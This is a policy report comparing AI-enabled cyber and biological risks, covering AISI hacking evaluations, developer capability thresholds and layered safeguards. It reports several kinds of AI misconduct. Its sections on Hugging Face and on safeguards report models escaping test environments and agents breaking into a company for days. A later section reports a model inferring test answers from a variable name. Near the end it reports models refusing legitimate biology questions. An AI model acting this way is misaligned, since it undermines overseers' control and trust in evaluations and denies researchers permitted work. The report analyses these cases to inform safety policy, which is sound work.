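The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability under controlled conditions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also succeeded at 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before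 April 2025.

This simulated attack is also a risk chain. If its 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to pass each one about 96 percent of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98 percent of the time to finish six in ten. Once a model is this reliable, a small improvement at each step can double its chance of completing the whole attack.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which involves the kind of computer systems that run industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that simulation before.

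AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

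These measurements may understate what Mythos Preview can do in some ways and overstate it in others. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell how much longer a task it could handle. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended organisations, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that models can get into at least some real companies, although that company's defenders caught them.

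Restricting the strongest models gives defenders only a short head start. In July 2026, AISI found that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best models at hacking. Open-weight models released in early and mid-2025 were six to ten months behind.

### The record in biology

The closest known case to an AI-enabled biological attack is an alleged plot in India. In 2025 police in Gujarat state arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to produce a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already online.

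Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, notes that it is unclear whether the answers helped the suspect. He also had medical training. If the allegations are true, the case shows that someone with a violent aim turned to chatbots for help, but not that the chatbots gave him an ability he had lacked.

Much of the other public evidence is what chatbots have told experts. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test its chatbot before release. He told the New York Times that it had described a plan for a biological attack and had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said that the conversations other scientists gave the newspaper lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Nobody can settle that dispute by trying out the plans, but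 AISI can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack a simulated network and counting how often it succeeds.

Terrorists do use AI for other weapons. *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article in the Irish Times, reports that University of Cambridge researchers found that militants from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram used several chatbots in combat operations and to design explosive devices. This supports Olvera's argument that violent people will mostly choose tools other than disease, even when AI could help with either.

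### The case for putting cyber first

A government with limited money could reasonably start with attacks that are already happening. They are frequent enough for it to see which defences work, and the models behind them are improving quickly. AISI warns that UK organisations will have to deal with the resulting risks "in the coming months" and sees "a critical window to build resilience". OpenAI expects incidents like the one at Hugging Face to become more common, and has since rated one of its models Critical for cyber risk.

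Current models may also be able to do more than the attacks so far have shown. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, so the people in its 2026 cases were using weaker ones.

There is less evidence that AI-enabled attacks can cause physical damage. AISI's second simulation involved industrial systems but had no defenders. The criminals in Anthropic's report claimed that they could control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers. Even if they could, that would be far less serious than a blackout that kills people.

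Past predictions of biological terrorism also count against ranking biological weapons above cyberattacks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center says that after the September 11 attacks, US Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. It suggests that officials who knew more about earlier terrorists' attempts to use biological weapons might have doubted that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with them. Those earlier terrorists, however, did not have help from AI.

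### The case for keeping biology first

None of these attacks weakens the argument that a pandemic could do far more harm. The damage that Anthropic and OpenAI describe is mostly stolen data and compromised accounts. Amodei wrote in his January essay that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about".

Other industry leaders seem to agree. Axios reports that it privately asked almost every leading figure in AI which risk worried them most, and nearly all named a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Axios calls this scenario plausible but not likely. Because the question was about their biggest worry, the answers are better evidence of what these people consider the worst outcome than of what they expect to happen.

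Defenders can learn from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. After that incident, OpenAI tightened its controls, reported the flaws its models had found and brought in outside investigators. With a contagious weapon, defenders might not get a chance to learn before a serious attack.

However, small failures help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If a developer can overlook repeated warnings in its own systems, small failures are less useful for learning than they appear.

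Biological risk is also harder to measure. Götting told the Financial Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically take slow, costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, added that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a biological weapon. A lack of measured progress is therefore less reassuring in biology than in cyber.

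### Will biology follow cyber?

Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, told the Financial Times that he anticipates "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", meaning a model whose biological abilities cause as much alarm as Mythos's hacking did. He thinks a serious incident could follow within a year. At an event in June, Amodei said the industry had benefited from seeing the danger appear in cyber first.

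Ken McCallum, head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Digi24 reports that he was concerned that terrorists could get such weapons more easily and that AI could produce unknown pathogens. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, thinks an organisation that used AI to make a pathogen more dangerous would still need experts, and that the model would add to what those experts could already do.

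No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but by that September Claude was doing most of the work in a state espionage campaign. In biology, OpenAI's o3 had matched a strong team of virologists on SecureBio's exam by April 2025, but 18 months later no AI-enabled biological attack was publicly known. EconoTimes reports that AISI found models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use routinely.

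One would expect this difference if laboratory work is a real barrier, but it is weak evidence that the biological danger is small. Even if the chance of an AI-enabled biological attack were 10 percent a year, there would be an 85 percent chance of none in 18 months.

### Urgency and severity

Much of the disagreement comes from using one ranking for both severity, which is how much harm an event would do, and urgency, which is how soon people have to act to prevent it. A person could reasonably want to deal with cyberattacks first and still think that biological weapons could do more harm.

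A single ranking requires multiplying severity by likelihood, and the result depends on how much, if at all, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic, which nobody knows. The table compares the expected yearly loss from that added risk with the damage from NotPetya, taken as $10 billion. It uses Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and the earlier assumption that preventing one death is worth $10 million.

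| Yearly chance of an epidemic that AI adds | Expected deaths per year | Equivalent loss | NotPetya-sized attacks with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 250 | $2.5 billion | One every four years |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2,500 | $25 billion | Five every two years |
| 1 percentage point | 25,000 | $250 billion | 25 a year |

In the first row, one extra cyberattack as costly as NotPetya every few years would make the cyber risk equal to the biological risk. In the last row, which is close to what Righetti's model implies for AI that passes both of his tests, the biological risk would still be much larger even with an attack of that size every month. Sceptics and those who worry most about biology could agree on how bad a pandemic would be and still choose different rows.

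Urgency also depends on more than which danger comes first. The latest time to start work on a defence is the date when the danger arrives minus the time the defence takes to build. With invented dates:

| Danger | Arrives | Defence takes | Latest time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Now | 6 months | 6 months ago |
| Biological attack, early | In 2 years | 5 years | 3 years ago |
| Biological attack, late | In 10 years | 5 years | In 5 years |

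If Hausenloy is roughly right about the timing, biology may be the more urgent problem as well as the more severe one, even though only cyberattacks are happening now. But cyber defence can reasonably come first if the physical barriers hold for another decade. RAND's warning that some biological safeguards would take years to build therefore matters as much to the timetable as any forecast of what models will be able to do. The Star reported that US federal budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025, although a White House official said the administration remained committed to keeping Americans safe.

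The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are a good reason to spend more on cyber defence immediately, but not to spend less on preventing a deliberate epidemic, because they provide almost no evidence of how likely one is or how many people it would kill. A government can pay for both, since the engineers who patch hospital computers are not the people who would develop vaccines. An AI company is more likely to have to choose, because it may have only a few weeks before a release to test a model for both dangers.

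## What capability thresholds have AI developers set for biology and for cyber?

Most leading AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Because a company may have only a few weeks to test a new model, it uses these thresholds to decide in advance which results would delay the release. In biology, developers have mostly treated models as past a threshold because they could not show that the models were below it. In cyber, OpenAI has concluded that two of its models actually reached its highest level.

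### The triggers side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk, while one at the Critical level could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Its 2026 policy instead uses CB-1 for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

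| Threshold | Biology and related weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables people with a basic relevant technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
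| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can be connected to equipment and make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turns them into working attacks without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
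| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | No formal threshold |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Can "substantially uplift" weapons development by state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | No formal threshold |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 (2026) | CB-1 covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones | No threshold among the changes in Anthropic's public log to May 2026 |

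OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes what a person can do with a model's help, while its cyber thresholds describe what the model itself can do. Researchers can test hacking by giving a model a target and seeing whether it breaks in, but to test the biological threshold directly, they would need novices, a comparison group and a laboratory.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology also requires only that a model help novices create a known threat, while Anthropic's CBRN-3 required help with deploying it too. A model that helped only with production might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold is also easier to reach because it compares models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, and CBRN-3 had no fixed baseline.

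A model could reach CBRN-4 by greatly speeding up a state's existing work, even if no novel weapon resulted. The later CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds separate known weapons from novel ones more clearly.

Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". In June, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the revision, but because it came just before a close decision, outsiders need to check whether the old wording would have given the same answer. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a marked-up copy of the May revision.

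### Why cyber had no threshold at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that needed significant investigation and might need stronger safeguards. It was concerned about models that could automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It also thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

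Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyber, but it promised to test models for the danger and to consider limiting access or releasing them in stages. Without a threshold, outsiders don't know in advance what test result should trigger a response. This makes it harder for them to hold the company accountable, even when its models are used in real attacks, as Claude was in the espionage campaign of 2025.

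A threat can also be severe without having its own threshold. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It said that the expertise needed is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

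Sceptics make a similar argument about physical barriers in biology. OpenAI evidently thinks the barriers are weaker in biology, or at least that it can measure more of the problem there.

### Deaths and dollars on one scale

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Economic damage alone also qualified under the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which used the phrase "many individuals" instead of thousands for deaths and injuries.

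If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's definition implicitly equates each victim with $100 million in losses. That is ten times the $10 million per death used earlier to compare cyberattacks with pandemics, so the definition sets a higher bar for financial losses. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would have had to be 20 times as costly to meet it.

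The CBRN thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy describe who receives help and what that person can then do. They contain no figures for deaths or money, so applying them doesn't require converting deaths into dollars.

Three other developers use different approaches:

- **Google DeepMind** has formal thresholds, called critical capability levels, for both subjects. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they depend on whether a model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The levels themselves give no number of deaths or dollars.
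- **Meta** also set formal thresholds for both in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It listed specific disasters, including large-scale economic damage from fraud, and promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of them.
- **xAI**, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, set a limit on behaviour instead of ability. A released model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. The company focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which implies $10 million per death.

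xAI's limit is easy to measure, but it does not show how dangerous the answers would be. A very capable model that answered 4 percent of the restricted requests would pass, while a weak model that answered 6 percent with useless advice would fail.

### What the companies decided

The table lists the main decisions since 2025.

| Date | Model | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards for CBRN-3 | Anthropic could not rule the threshold out |
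| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | OpenAI treated it as High |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2 | A closer judgement than for earlier models |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | OpenAI concluded that it met the definition |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology | Precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | At CB-1 but below CB-2 | Anthropic's judgement |
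| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cyber | OpenAI's classification |

Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without establishing that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. A month later, OpenAI described its preparations for models approaching its High capability level in biology. In July it applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites and other software, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

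OpenAI prepared for High cyber ability in a similar way. In December 2025 it was already assuming that new models could reach a High level of risk, according to a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model it treated as High in cyber.

That decision led safety experts to accuse OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required against the model itself acting harmfully, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

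The framework's wording gives some support to both sides. Its list of requirements for a High cyber model includes these safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no condition about independence. But the description of the risk next to it mentions long-range autonomy, and OpenAI relied on that passage. An exact capability threshold therefore did not settle what the company had to do once a model reached it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days, so the same defence would be harder for OpenAI to use in their case.

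### Acting before proof

Anthropic wrote the precautionary rule into its 2025 policy. To use weaker safeguards, the company had to show through testing that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it promised to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the test results and other evidence, and can ask for more research before recommending a decision. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

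The case for adding safeguards before a model is proven dangerous depends on how the expense of unneeded safeguards compares with the harm from leaving out needed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. They would be worth buying if the chance of danger were above 5 percent. Waiting for proof would be a poor policy, because the company would do nothing even at a 50 percent chance.

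By the same reasoning, if the company had to stop development at a cost of $500 million, the chance of danger would need to be above 50 percent to justify it. A rule that requires a response whenever danger cannot be ruled out ignores the cost of responding. Such a rule works best when the safeguards are moderately priced, which Anthropic says was true of those it introduced in 2025. Anthropic doubts that it could meet the requirements of higher levels alone.

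A precautionary rule can also leave a company in doubt for a long time. Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high.

A capability test can help rule out danger even if passing it is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and that 99 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones pass. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 22 percent. Once nearly every new model passes, the test provides little information, and a company that requires safeguards for any model that passes will keep them without learning whether they are needed.

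### When the laboratory evidence disagrees

The Active Site trial took place in the summer of 2025, as Anthropic and OpenAI were first applying their biological safeguards. Taken literally, OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to help novices enough that they can create a threat, but in the trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet.

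The result does not prove the companies wrong. They had said they could not rule out the danger, and a trial with so few completions could not rule it out either. The trial also compared models with the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

These precautionary decisions are policy choices made under uncertainty, not findings about novices. OpenAI can treat the model as High without showing that it enables novices to make biological weapons, a claim that would need much stronger evidence.

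Anthropic supported the laboratory trial but considers its results ambiguous, partly because stronger models appear before such studies end. The disagreement is hard to settle if a company can dismiss every reassuring trial as out of date. To avoid this, a company could state before a trial how small a gain would justify removing a safeguard, and how old the tested models can be for the results to count.

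Precaution also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it now says that its own uncertainty makes for a weak case. A company can reasonably protect its own product against a danger it cannot rule out, but it is harder to ask a whole industry to do the same on that basis.

### One model with two ratings

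OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology because it scored above a warning level on three of four written tests. On most of the tests, about one expert in five reaches the warning level. OpenAI also reports the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer, so that safety training does not hide what the model knows.

| Written test | Score | Counting refusals as correct | Warning level |
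|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would have been above the warning level on only two tests. The adjustment changes the result for the 60-question tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or given a deliberately incomplete answer. Leaving those 16 out would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86 percent. That is still above the warning level, so OpenAI's conclusion about this test doesn't depend on assuming that the model knew every answer it withheld.

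A bigger problem is that OpenAI thinks two of the three tests with high scores may now be so easy that they can't distinguish between strong models, and it may retire them. That would leave one test above its warning level and one below.

All four are also tests of the model alone. OpenAI believes tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices, but a written test can measure only the part of that knowledge that experts managed to write down. The company calls its decision precautionary and says further laboratory studies may change it. It does not say how small a gain those studies would have to show.

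For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of them. Its closest result was 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600, and the previous model scored almost the same on that test. OpenAI says most of these warning levels are difficult to set, and it consulted 14 outside experts on them.

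These tests provide evidence about the first part of the Critical definition, an expert developing a new threat, but much less about the second, a model completing the whole process through laboratory equipment. OpenAI plans to cover more routes to harm. It has also retired an older design test, partly because some versions of the model inferred from the name of a computer variable that only one answer in each set was correct.

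The cyber decision rests on more direct evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

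In biology, OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025 and still called its decision precautionary almost 14 months later. Testers can find out within days whether a computer attack works, but they have no equivalent test for a biological weapon.

The cyber decision still required some judgement. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's public account describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Such software runs on a very large number of computers, so these attacks are important, but they do not by themselves show that the model could break into most other kinds of system. Astra's perfect score on a public hacking test is weaker evidence, because some of the flaws were probably in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with another it had memorised. OpenAI responded by building a new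 test from 20 recent flaws.

In November, NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the new model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the makers of Firefox and Linux can check the flaws reported to them.

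### What happens at Critical

OpenAI promises in its framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it stopped only some of its work on Astra. After the August warning, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By September it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

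Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when it had specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 framework contains no detailed standard for a Critical model, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it said it would "evolve" the framework, but it seems to have classified Astra two weeks later without first publishing a new version. Outsiders can read about the measures it took but had no published standard to compare them with.

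The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other company. The reasoning is that one developer's safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. However, a provision like this makes each developer's restraint depend partly on its least careful competitor.

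### Does Critical in cyber mean worse than High in biology?

The levels in OpenAI's framework measure how far a model has advanced within one field, and OpenAI has never claimed that the scales for different fields match. The first Critical rating came in cyber, but this does not imply that OpenAI now considers cyberattacks the graver threat.

In its framework, OpenAI describes different harms for the Critical levels in biology and cyber. For biology, it warns that a new threat as deadly and contagious as the worst known agents could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available. For cyber, it warns of catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems, but gives no number of deaths. OpenAI also tests biology before chemistry because of the "higher potential severity" of biological threats, although Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological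 ones. It uses the biological results to judge both, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry could be rated too low.

The Critical rating does imply that the cyber danger is more immediate. OpenAI has seen Astra do what the cyber definition describes, but it has not seen a model enable a novice to make a biological weapon. The rating also means that the danger begins before release, because a model with these abilities could do damage from inside the company developing it, whereas a chatbot's biological advice does harm only if someone acts on it.

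The order of the ratings may reflect how long testing takes as much as how dangerous the models are. If a model became equally dangerous in both fields at the same time, testers could confirm the cyber danger within weeks but might need a year to confirm the biological one. By then, the developer would probably have released a stronger model.

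## How do the safeguards on models differ between biology and cyber?

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer must decide what each kind of user may ask of it. Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in software, but not for professional research in biology. The rules differ partly because defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, while few people have a legitimate need for knowledge specific to biological weapons.

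Developers use similar safeguards in both fields. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers to catch what the models fail to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also monitor accounts and vet people who want access to more advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times.

### How the layers work

OpenAI describes in detail the layers of safeguards around GPT-6 Astra. If the model does not refuse a request, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. When it does, a slower model trained on OpenAI's rules reads the answer and blocks it if the risk is high. In some riskier uses, another classifier monitors activity inside Astra as it writes. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check finishes.

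When an account repeatedly triggers these systems, OpenAI may review it, refuse more of its requests or ban it. In May 2025, Anthropic planned similar safeguards for Claude Opus 4, along with a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses.

Multiple safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose the model wrongly answers 5 percent of dangerous requests and the classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous answers. If those errors are independent, one dangerous request in 400 gets through, compared with one in 20 if both safeguards fail on the same requests. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

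A single safeguard failure also matters less in biology than in cyber, where one working attack on widely used software could do great damage. OpenAI thinks a biological attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it designs its safeguards to make the whole process slow and difficult. If someone needed 20 useful answers and only one request in 400 succeeded, they would have to make about 8,000 requests, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice.

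That reasoning fails if someone finds a method that defeats the safeguards every time. OpenAI thinks such methods probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them hard to find.

Cyber safeguards must also restrain the model itself, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions during tool use, and can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. The system runs alongside the model, so some harm may occur before it intervenes.

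### From a narrow block to a broad one

When Anthropic first strengthened its protections in 2025, it described them as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks. It made them much broader as its models improved. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected a biology question, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's launch by weeks or months.

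In August 2026 it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology conversations to the weaker model. Most of that reduction should be in health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology or drug development.

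Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the two forms of the next version. Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone on Fable 5.1 | Health questions and basic biology | Finding flaws in software |
| Passed to a weaker model | Research and development in the life sciences | Trial attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw, and scanning compiled software |
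| Open to vetted users | Professional research with Mythos 5.1 | Defensive work, and trial attacks for some organisations |
| Forbidden to everyone | Helping to produce weapons | Extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and other listed harms |

Anthropic's cyber programme is more finely graded. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers as of October 2026:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
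- **Red Team Access** covers authorised trial attacks and the tools for them. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each.
- **Specialized Access** covers trial attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

OpenAI reports that, with ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, a form of vetted access, it completed 92 percent. On trial attacks, vetted access raised the figure from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. The previous model's scores rose by similar amounts, so what users can get depends much more on their level of access than on which of the two models they use.

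Vetting does not give users full access. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, users with Daybreak Blue would have received full help with only 3.5 percent of them. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Why defenders get more in cyber

In cybersecurity, giving many defenders access to a strong model is itself a safeguard, because they can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In biology, a vaccine developer may need some detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen, but most doctors, teachers and biologists do not.

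Cyber safeguards can also separate some defensive work from attacks. Anthropic allows Claude Opus 5 to search source code, the form in which programmers write software, for flaws at every access level. It blocks searches of compiled software, the form in which companies usually sell it, which attackers do more often. Defenders often have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The distinction is imperfect, since defenders may need to examine software they bought and attackers can read open-source code.

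In biology, the same experiment can help develop a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic points out that making some live vaccines requires growing the pathogen they protect against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Few people need weapons-specific biology, but many need the research around it, so a classifier that blocks a wide range of related requests for safety interferes with useful work.

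Developers can also establish permission more easily in cyber. A company's own testing team must confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the target system approves each trial attack in advance. Nobody owns a virus in the way a company owns its network, so in biology the developer mostly has to judge the researcher's institution. OpenAI considers institutions' biosafety and security controls before admitting them to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Amodei said in June that pharmaceutical companies already have procedures for dangerous material, and that AI companies could build on them.

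Institutional checks work best against impostors and careless users. They are weaker against a state programme that has real laboratories and a plausible medical purpose. Some of the research for which state-linked scientists used Claude had such a purpose. A novice working alone should find the checks much harder to pass than a state programme would.

The possible severity of a pandemic gives developers another reason to accept more mistaken refusals in biology than in cyber. That reason is weakest for elementary questions, which a textbook could answer equally well.

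### The cost in money and useful answers

In his January essay, Amodei put the cost of the computing power that classifiers use at close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He worries that companies will drop classifiers to save money, since each company saves the full cost while the rest of the world bears most of the added risk. At the time, nothing required a company to keep its classifiers, and not every company had them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

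The bigger problem for researchers is losing useful answers. When dangerous users are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 out of ten million biology questions come from someone who wants a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 100,000 harmless questions, more than 1,000 for every dangerous one it caught. Passing these questions to a weaker model does less harm than refusing them, but it still hurts scientists who need the stronger model.

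*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede, 2026) describes Claude's safeguards as too strict and erratic. In the same week, a Claude Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. Refusals like these inconvenience users without clearly making anyone safer.

In September 2026, Bede and a colleague who is a molecular biologist asked several models a research question about a laboratory method for removing human material from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered.

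| Model | Best grade | Cost of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | $0.36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 |

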